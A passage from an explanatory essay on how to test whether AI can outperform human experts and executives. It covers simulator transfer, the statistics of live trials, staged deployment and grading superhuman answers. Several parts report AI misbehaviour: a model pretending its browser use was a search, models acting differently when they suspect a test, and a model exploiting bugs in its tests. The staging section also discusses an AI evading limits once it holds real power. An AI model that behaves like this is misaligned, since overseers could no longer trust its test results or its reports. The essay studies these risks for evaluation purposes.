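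The simulation's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 write the replies again. In a perfect simulation, the model would misbehave as often as it had in real use. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulated environment rather than from a change in what users asked. Without those errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

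In the trading study, the software reproduced the exchange well but the market changed. By contrast, ChatGPT's users changed relatively little between releases, and the researchers mostly needed to improve their software. They suspect the main fault was that they generated the replies with different software from the one that runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since corrected this.

Predictions based on older conversations were less accurate. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error across three models rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even with recent conversations, the method measures how often a model misbehaves in single replies, which is easier to predict than whether it could run a company.

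### Rides and warehouses

Simulators have also done fairly well in logistics, which is closer to the store chain's business. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way for the ride-hailing company DiDi to match drivers with passengers. A language model describes different types of drivers and passengers, and the matching software uses these descriptions to predict who will accept or cancel a ride. The simulator replayed five days of real orders and driver availability in three Brazilian cities.

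In one of these cities, the new method raised the total value of rides by 4.02% in the simulator but by only 0.47% in a 14-day live experiment. Every reported measure, including completed rides and cancellations, still improved.

Lyu and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the smaller gain in live use. The simulator used the same prediction model to choose matches and to decide whether drivers and passengers accepted them, so the model's errors about drivers never lowered the method's simulated results. The simulator also left out complications such as drivers who work for several apps at once. The choice of baseline may also have contributed, because the simulated gain is relative to simple matching by pickup distance, while the live control group presumably used DiDi's existing system, which is harder to beat.

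The researchers trust the simulator to show whether a method helps and which methods are better, but not how large the gain will be. The live experiment supports trusting the simulator on whether a method helps, but it couldn't test the ranking of methods because only one new method went live.

Research at Amazon gives some evidence that results in a simulator can show which model will do best in the real world. In *Ready from Day 1*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) trained several models in a simulator to forecast how much stock would arrive at warehouses. The model that took account of the mix of products did best in simulation when that mix changed, and it also did best on real deliveries. When the company was limiting deliveries to save capacity, the model's average error was 11.1%, compared with 13.3% and 18.1% for the two alternatives. The researchers also built a model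 that controls the flow of stock, but they have tested it only in simulation.

The same team directly compared simulated data with historical records in a second study, *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026). They trained one copy of a forecasting model on records from before a company changed its rules for ordering stock, and another on simulations of the new rules. They then checked both models' forecasts against what happened after the company adopted the new rules, once for about 20,000 products over a year and once for about 100,000 products over three months.

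The simulator-trained copy was more accurate in both cases. For forecasts two weeks ahead, its average error was 11.7% in the first case, compared with 14.8% for the copy trained on records. In the second case, it was 15.3%, compared with 27.8%. The researchers think the difference was larger in the second case because the new rules departed further from the old ones. This is good evidence that a simulator can be more useful than historical records when a company does something new, at least if it is a variation on a familiar process.

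The simulator tracked sales closely but poorly predicted how much of each product the company would order. Its forecasts of total deliveries were still useful, probably because errors for individual products partly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which parts of a simulator have to be accurate for its results to hold in the real world.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting has a more established sequence of tests than any of these fields. Researchers can run a model on past weather, check its forecasts at weather stations left out of its training, and then use it for live forecasts. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for a new AI model from Google.

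For the historical test, the researchers trained the model on data up to the end of 2023 and had it forecast the weather in 2024. Its errors for the upper atmosphere were roughly 5% smaller than its predecessor's. At weather stations that were not in its training data, its errors for short-range temperature forecasts were up to 30% smaller. From 1 July to 11 August 2026, the researchers compared live forecasts from both Google models and a leading AI model from ECMWF, the European weather centre, and the new model was still the most accurate. For wind speed at weather stations, the size of its advantage also held, at about 5% in both the historical and the live test.

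The live test was short, and the developers ran it themselves. They had also retrained the new model on data up to the end of June 2026, including data from ECMWF's latest forecasting system. The predecessor had not been trained on data from that system, so the comparison favoured the new model. However, Rasp and colleagues also cite a report by the US National Hurricane Center as evidence that an earlier Google model set a new standard for cyclone forecasts in the 2025 season.

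AI weather models have another advantage in historical tests. Physics-based models often run on past weather with different settings from those forecasters use today. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) points out that the version of an AI model that researchers test on past weather can be the same one that makes the live forecasts. For that study, researchers ran several models on weather from 1965 to 1978 to get more examples of rare events.

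Transfer to the real world is most doubtful for rare events. According to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), earlier studies found serious weaknesses in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones, which raised the concern that the models work only in conditions that are common in their training data. The paper found, however, that the AI models in operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than worldwide.

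The choice of ground truth also affects the results for extremes. Meteorologists don't have thermometers everywhere, so they often score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two such reconstructions. With one of them, the AI models' overall advantage over a physics-based model disappeared at high thresholds, though the AI models still missed fewer heat records.

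### When a result is likely to carry over

The atmosphere obeys the same physical laws from one year to the next and doesn't react to weather forecasts, but traders react to predictions about prices. If a pattern in prices makes money, others will copy it until the profit disappears. A historical test is therefore most trustworthy when whatever produced the old outcomes is still at work and nobody has a reason to change it.

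Simulator results may also hold better in the real world when less of the simulation is made up. Amazon's simulator replays real demand, prices and delivery times and calculates only how orders affect stock. The ChatGPT simulation uses real conversations and generates one reply. CEO-Bench, by contrast, simulates every customer. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results.

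For the store chain, a simulated improvement in stock ordering would probably carry over to its real stores, but with a smaller gain than the simulator predicts. A pricing strategy that did well against a rival's behaviour in 2025 is much riskier, because the rival can respond. None of these studies tested a one-off decision such as buying a rival.

If the converted shops earn less than the simulator predicted, the trading and ChatGPT studies also suggest that the chain could rerun it with the actual fuel costs, rival prices and overall demand. If the simulator then gives roughly the right profit, the original forecast probably failed because conditions changed. If the simulator is still wrong, its rules about shoppers or staff are probably at fault, and the chain shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether to convert more shops.

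## How many real-world trials are needed and what they cost

A test in a real company has no transfer gap, but each trial is slow, expensive and possibly harmful. Live tests are therefore practical only if a few trials are enough to show whether the AI is capable, and often they aren't.

### Why one success proves little

In Mustafa Suleyman's test, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. An AI with no business sense at all could bet the money on fair coin flips until it either reached $1 million or went broke. Fair bets don't change the average outcome, so if p is its chance of reaching the target,

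p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000, which gives p = 10%.

Fees would lower this a little. But if a hundred people each let an AI gamble this way, about ten would end up with $1 million, and we'd hear only about them.

More attempts help separate skill from luck. Suppose a skilled system would succeed on 30% of attempts, and the examiner requires at least six successes in 25 independent attempts. The skilled system would pass about 81% of the time, and a gambling system about 3% of the time. This test puts $2.5 million at risk.

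The attempts have to be independent, though, and 25 shops aren't independent if they all open at the start of the same boom. Other advantages could also help all of them. A rich sponsor can cover losses until business picks up. Customers may come because they're curious about an AI shopkeeper, and suppliers may offer better terms to a business backed by a famous AI company. Staff may quietly correct the AI's mistakes, as Luna's staff did. Repeating the test doesn't remove these advantages, so the examiner would need a comparison group of human shopkeepers with the same money, publicity and staff.

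### Failures that almost never happen

An AI executive could run a store chain well for years and then make one ruinous purchase. The examiner therefore has to show that such failures are rare, which takes far more trials than showing that the AI usually does well.

If a system fails once in every N trials on average, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/N).

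To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in N, the examiner needs at least N × ln 20, or about 3N, trials without a failure. An AI that failed once in N trials on average would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For example, 300 decisions without a disaster give 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in 100 decisions.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, does this calculation for driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there was about one death for every 92 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do that.

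That is the best case, because one death during the test would raise the requirement from about 3N to about 4.7N, or 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because the examiner would have to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods.

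Their calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, calls it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to earlier evidence. Suppose a new car is either ten times as safe as human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it covers 100 million miles without a death. The safe car would do this about 90% of the time and the dangerous one about 11%. An engineer who was already 90% sure that the car was safe should now be 99% sure, but a sceptical regulator who was only 10% sure should now be 47% sure.

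### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, which is almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The table compares the cars' crashes with the number Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts come from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

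| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the last row. If three serious crashes occurred, the true average for that distance is very unlikely to be above nine, let alone 58.

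Deaths are still too rare to compare on their own. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance, although city streets differ from the national average. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately.

How safe a fleet appears depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. Human drivers have about 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a fleet could appear to become much safer just by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Waymo weights its human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also has to allow for crashes that people never report to the police, about a third of those involving injuries.

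Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars are safer than average drivers on these streets. It doesn't show that they are superhuman, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would test that claim better, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record also includes no freeway driving and almost no driving in snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

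Waymo also kept changing its software during those 271 million miles. It pools the versions because separating them would leave too little data on each. The total therefore describes the whole programme rather than the version on the road today, which Waymo reviews separately before release. An AI company that replaces its model every few months would have the same problem supporting a claim about an AI executive.

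### How long it takes to recognise a good investor

Investors can't wait for 3N trials either, so they measure skill by comparing a fund's gains with how much they fluctuate. The usual measure is the Sharpe ratio. O’Connor, in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, defines it as

Sharpe ratio = average return above cash / standard deviation of that return.

A fund that beats cash by 5 percentage points in an average year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

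Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, show how the ratio relates to the t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average return is from zero:

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years).

A t-statistic of 2 corresponds roughly to 95% confidence that the investor isn't just lucky. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, reaching it takes (2/0.5)² = 16 years. As with the forecasting questions, an investor with exactly that much skill would still miss the threshold about half the time, so the last column gives the years needed for an 80% chance of reaching it.

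| Sharpe ratio per year | Years to reach t = 2 on average | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Checking the fund every day instead of every year doesn't shorten the wait. Daily checks give more observations, but the average gain is much smaller relative to the fluctuations over a day than over a year, and the two effects cancel out. In a four-week trial, like the one that traded cryptocurrency with real money, an investor would need a Sharpe ratio of about 7 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

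Beating cash is also a low standard for a supposedly superhuman investor. The examiner should instead subtract the best human investors' returns from the AI's, which leaves a smaller lead to detect. If the ratio for that lead were 0.25, the test would take 64 years.

The wait is even longer if the AI's developer tried many strategies and showed the examiner only the best. Each worthless strategy has a 5% chance of looking significant, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Harvey and Liu also give an example of a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years, which looks very impressive if it was the only one tried. If it was the best of 200, it is only as impressive as a single strategy with a ratio of 0.32.

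Even a long record can hide a serious risk. Suppose a strategy earns steady profits but has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. Its Sharpe ratio will be high until that loss happens, and it has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without it.

### One company, one history

A chief executive's record is harder to judge than an investor's. Suppose the AI raises the store chain's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, a huge contribution for one executive, and luck moves that growth up or down by about 10 points a year. The ratio of improvement to luck is again 0.5, so the improvement would take about 16 years to detect.

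Even that is optimistic, because it assumes we know how fast profits would have grown without the AI. There is only one company, so there is no control group. The examiner could compare the chain with its rivals, but their growth isn't a reliable baseline, since the AI may have taken customers from them.

The remedy is a randomised trial. The examiner takes a group of similar companies and flips a coin to decide which ones the AI will run. Booms, lucky locations and loyal staff are then about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. With the same 5-point effect and 10-point fluctuations, a one-year trial would need about

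2 × (2.8/0.5)² ≈ 63 companies in each group,

where 2.8 is the multiplier for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If each company cost the $1 million that Skyfall is willing to pay, all 126 would cost $126 million. For chains with several hundred stores, the price would be absurd. To test the claim about the best living executives, the examiner would also have to persuade 63 of them to run the other group.

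The chain could instead let the AI set prices in a randomly chosen half of its stores. This is much cheaper, but the stores can affect each other. If an AI-run store cuts its prices and takes customers from a nearby store in the other half, both the first store's gain and the second store's loss make the AI look better, although the chain has gained nothing.

### A trial with programmers

Most randomised trials of AI in real work have tested whether it helps people rather than whether it can replace them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for the nonprofit METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers. The programmers worked on large, well-known software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years.

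Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI for each of the 246 jobs. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. A job took two hours on average, and other contributors usually checked the finished work.

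The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts had also expected AI to cut the time, by nearly 40%. So people who work with an AI every day can be mistaken about whether it helps, and an executive's impression that a new system is working well is poor evidence that it is.

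The design avoided a weakness in earlier studies, which counted things like lines of code. AI can increase that count without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code for the same job. Becker and colleagues set the list of jobs before the coin flips, so splitting one job into three couldn't make AI look more productive. Without randomisation, it's hard to know which results to believe. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI tools at Microsoft, lists earlier research that inferred AI use from indirect signs, with results ranging from no effect to 40% more completed changes to software.

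The trial included only 16 programmers, who reported their own working times. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI is unhelpful in other kinds of work, or that later models would be unhelpful.

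### Results about last year's model

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with more programmers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had judged the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

AI now appeared to save time rather than add to it. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true savings were probably larger, because the people who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to avoid a trial that might require them to work without it. The blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that programmers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, though the data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the gain.

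The problem would be worse with executives. If owners came to believe that an AI could run their companies much better than people could, few would agree to a trial that might randomly assign them a human executive.

Models also change during a trial. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 under its standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so a model tested in a two-year trial of an AI executive could easily be obsolete by the end. If the examiners upgraded the model during the trial, the result would be an average over several models, like Waymo's pooled miles. A new version can be worse than the old one at some tasks, so a strong record for earlier models doesn't guarantee that the latest one will do as well.

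### Money, time and harm

The trial with 16 programmers was fairly cheap. Their pay came to about $74,000 ($150 an hour for roughly 490 hours), not counting the researchers' salaries. It was cheap because each job took about two hours, and one programmer could do many jobs, some with AI and some without. By contrast, a chief executive's decisions can take years to show results.

Participants in that trial agreed to take part, and the worst likely outcome was a delayed bug fix. A live test of an AI executive could affect people who haven't agreed to it. The chain's staff could lose their jobs, its suppliers might go unpaid, and its share price could affect the pensions of people who have never heard of the test.

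For driverless cars, the 96 deaths needed for a precise estimate would be the deaths of real people. However, if the cars were as safe as human drivers, about as many people would have died had humans driven the same distance. Waiting for more evidence also harms people. Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

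That argument works when each failure does limited damage. A crash kills a few people at most, and the company can then take the fleet off the road. The argument is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could do irreversible damage.

### Can a powerful system be tested by releasing it?

Some people argue that a sufficiently capable AI can't be safely tested by releasing it, because the examiner would discover the danger only after the damage was done. A rule that needs 3N trials is useless if one failure would be catastrophic for everybody and make further trials impossible.

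Starting with small trials assumes that the system will behave the same way when it has more power. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, an essay about superintelligent AI, gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that a very capable AI would see through a developer's attempt to keep it well behaved by making it suspect that the real world was just another test. For example, the AI could make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch how the market responded. A simulation could easily fake a billion dumb trades, but it would be extremely hard to fake a billion that each showed human intelligence.

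If the essay is right, a dangerous system could behave perfectly throughout a small trial and change its behaviour once it controlled something important. The essay isn't evidence that any current system would do this, but it mentions METR's finding that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly.

Defenders of live testing can reply that staged deployment limits the loss. The chain could let the AI run three stores, then 30, then all 300. At each stage, the chain could cap the AI's spending, require a person to approve large contracts, and keep the power to reverse the AI's decisions. If three stores bring in 1% of the chain's revenue and the AI can't affect anything else, the chain could afford even a complete failure.

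Waymo expands in roughly this way. In new cities, it first drives with a specialist in the car, then offers rides without one to employees only, and later to the public. In Dallas, it was carrying passengers on city streets before it began driverless testing on freeways.

The reply assumes that the system can't get around its limits. A bank can enforce a spending cap on an AI that has no way to bypass it, but METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in its software tests. That behaviour invalidates a score in a sealed test, whereas an AI in a live company might exploit a bug in the payment system or persuade a manager to approve something that the rules forbid. Staging is therefore a good answer for systems that we can reliably contain, which probably include an AI that sets sandwich prices. For a system that could defeat its limits, the examiner would need evidence that doesn't depend on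 releasing it.

### What staging does to the evidence

Small stages limit the chain's losses, but they also limit what the examiner can learn. If the AI runs three stores for ten months without a disaster, the examiner has 30 store-months of evidence. By the 3N rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that disasters happen less than once in ten store-months on average. For a chain of 300 stores, that could still mean almost 30 disasters a month.

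The caps also change what the trial tests. If a person has to approve every large contract, the stores' results partly reflect that person's judgment. Stopping the AI at the first sign of trouble protects the company, but then nobody learns whether its strange decision would have been disastrous or brilliant. If the AI isn't allowed to make bold decisions, the trial can't show whether it makes them better than the best executives, only whether it handles routine ones well.

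The order of the stages also matters, because a company will want to start where the work is easy, such as in cities with mild weather, and the results will then overstate the system's ability. The chain could avoid this by choosing the stores for each stage at random. The stores that don't have the system yet would also provide a control group at almost no extra cost, because the chain already planned to leave them unchanged until a later stage.

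### Who found the enzyme system?

Even after a clear success, the AI's share of the credit may be uncertain. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that the system shares features with CRISPR, though nobody has yet established what it does or whether it can edit genes.

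According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the discovery began when Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent then noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the odder enzymes. Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction, and that this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

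Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their work, but The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

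The two sides also disagree about what was new. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and says Claude's contribution was to notice the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team had found the pattern too, more than a year earlier.

There is no established evidence that Mestre's work reached the model, and the search could have found the pattern without it, since the pattern was in the database. But the case shows that live tests are not necessarily safe from leakage. Somebody may already have the answer to a question in an unfinished manuscript, even if no published paper answers it. If that person uses an AI to edit the manuscript, outsiders can rely only on the company's account of where the text went.

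If Anthropic is right, Claude found the pattern independently. That is impressive, but it would be weak evidence of superhuman ability because a human team had apparently found the pattern first. Claude's speed would be the strongest evidence in its favour, but the 21 hours exclude the time people spent choosing the question and doing the laboratory work.

An examiner could give the same database and prompts to a model from a company whose products Mestre's team had never used. If that model also found the pattern, Mestre's conversations with Claude wouldn't be needed to explain the discovery. The examiner would need the exact prompts, which The Irish Times says Anthropic's scientists did not describe, and would have to run the test before news of the discovery entered the other model's training data.

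## Who can grade an answer better than any human's

In the enzyme case, biologists on both sides could see the repeating pattern in the database for themselves. Grading is much harder when an AI gives an answer that no expert would have reached, because experts may not be able to tell whether it is brilliant or wrong.

To illustrate the problem, Manheim imagines examiners in 1970 who want to measure the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, a leading program of the time, wins some tournaments but can't compete with grandmasters, so the examiners ask grandmasters to grade its moves. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, because the programs that grandmasters graded highly would also have played best. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, since the moves that grandmasters favour aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later, the programs all played better than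 the best people, and a low grade might have meant only that the grandmaster hadn't understood the move.

### Full marks and wrong marks

Many AI tests resemble the grandmasters' grades because examiners score the system against human experts' answers. The maximum score on such a test can be too low to measure superhuman ability. If an AI and the best human contestants all get full marks in a mathematics contest, the result doesn't show whether the AI is slightly better or far better. Manheim sees a similar problem with driverless cars. They have to obey the speed limit, so nobody learns whether they could drive safely at speeds no person could handle.

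Harder questions let a test measure higher ability, but only while somebody knows the right answers. When the experts are wrong, the test marks a correct answer as a mistake. Manheim's example is an AI that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see it. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans. Radiologists find cancer in 50, and another ten have tumours too faint for anyone to see. One AI has learned to agree with the radiologists every time, and another finds all 60 cancers.

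| System | Cancers reported | Accuracy by the radiologists' answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the radiologists | 50 | 100% | 99% |
| Finds every cancer | 60 | 99% | 100% |

The better system comes second. If its developers then trained it on the radiologists' answers, they would be teaching it to ignore faint tumours.

Manheim thinks treatment is even harder to grade than diagnosis. A missed tumour may grow until doctors can see it. But if an AI recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they won't prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

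### Letting the systems compete

Chess programs now get their ratings by playing each other. The usual system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player's rating goes up if they score more than the formula predicts and down if they score less.

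Suppose the world champion has a rating of 2,850 and a program has 3,250. The program should score 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) ≈ 0.91 points per game against the champion. If a newer program beats the first by the same margin, its rating is 3,650, and the champion should score only about 0.01 points per game against it. In a ten-game match, the champion might easily fail to score against either program, but games between the two programs would show which is stronger. According to Manheim, we know from such comparisons that programs took about a decade to pull far ahead of people after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

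Competition works only when the winner doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Some websites rank chatbots by asking people to vote for the better of two answers, but a voter who can't recognise the better answer is in the same position as the grandmaster grading a move they don't understand.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Sometimes a weak grader can check a strong system's work. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 600-digit number may be beyond every computer on Earth, but anyone with a laptop can multiply the two primes and confirm the answer.

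Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how Andrew Strominger and his colleagues got stuck on a physics problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Strominger wasn't sure he could have found the answer himself without unlimited time.

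Most of an executive's decisions can't be checked like this. If the store chain's AI recommends buying a rival, no calculation will confirm that the advice is right.

### Waiting for the outcome

An examiner could find out whether the AI was right about the ten faint tumours by waiting to see whether they grow. This would be cruel to new patients, but hospitals have old scans of people whose later health is known, so the examiner can use a historical test instead. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. The examiner also can only use cases with an observed outcome, which rules out treatments that doctors refused to give.

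### Catching contradictions

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed a method that needs neither an outcome nor an expert. An examiner who can't tell whether an answer is right can still notice when two answers contradict each other. They found that a chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules. The program may play far better than any person, but it can't be right about both boards. They also found that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record.

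Forecasts can contradict each other too. Suppose the store chain's AI gives a 60% chance that sales will rise next year and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that they won't. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more.

Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues developed this into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), based on how much a trader could earn by betting against the forecasts. If an AI gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 55% chance, the trader could sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 and 55 cents, pay out $1 whatever happens, and keep 15 cents. Forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, so the method gives an early indication of accuracy on questions that may take years to settle.

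But a system can pass these checks and still be wrong. For example, answering 50% to both questions about sales would be consistent. Consistency checks can therefore expose errors in a superhuman system, but can't show that it is superhuman.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to recognise superhuman ability, because software can check a proof that no human could have found. OpenAI tested this in September 2026 with one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

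The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that some flows don't. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes the system's example. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth external force produces a vortex that spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI says the official problem description allows this kind of solution.

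OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes a timeline in which AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to produce and verify the Lean version.

The two versions don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains how this can happen with a much simpler example. Someone claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². The claim is true, but the factorization is wrong. When x is 0, the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. When Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra this argument and asked for a Lean version, it produced a valid proof using the correct factors, which could lead a reader to assume wrongly that Lean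 had checked the original argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof. For example, to control one function, the written version uses four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change) of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, though they don't claim the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

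One valid proof is enough to show that an AI can solve the problem, but it is weaker evidence that the model did something people couldn't. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI tools on related problems for almost a year and made a breakthrough in August. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its attempt after hearing about their work. He also says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, its coding tool. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the two announced a stronger result than OpenAI's in November.

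### What nobody had checked in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Publishing that number partly answers Terence Tao's complaint about unreported failures. But OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so others can't tell how much help the model received. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt should be treated as unverified until people can replicate them.

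The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says about 42% of the main results had Lean versions at that time. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half the results were released without full verification. People still had to grade those results, and they had hundreds of unfamiliar papers to read.

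A later result can show that a theorem is true without showing that an earlier proof of it is correct. One of the October manuscripts reportedly claims that the Riemann zeta function, which helps mathematicians study prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. In November, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the function's non-trivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The October claim follows directly from this result, even if the manuscript's proof contains a mistake.

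### Does the theorem answer the question?

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Nobody could read all of it, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Several independent checkers had accepted every step, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics. Experts had already examined that statement. People therefore needed to understand only the short statement and could leave checking the proof to the software.

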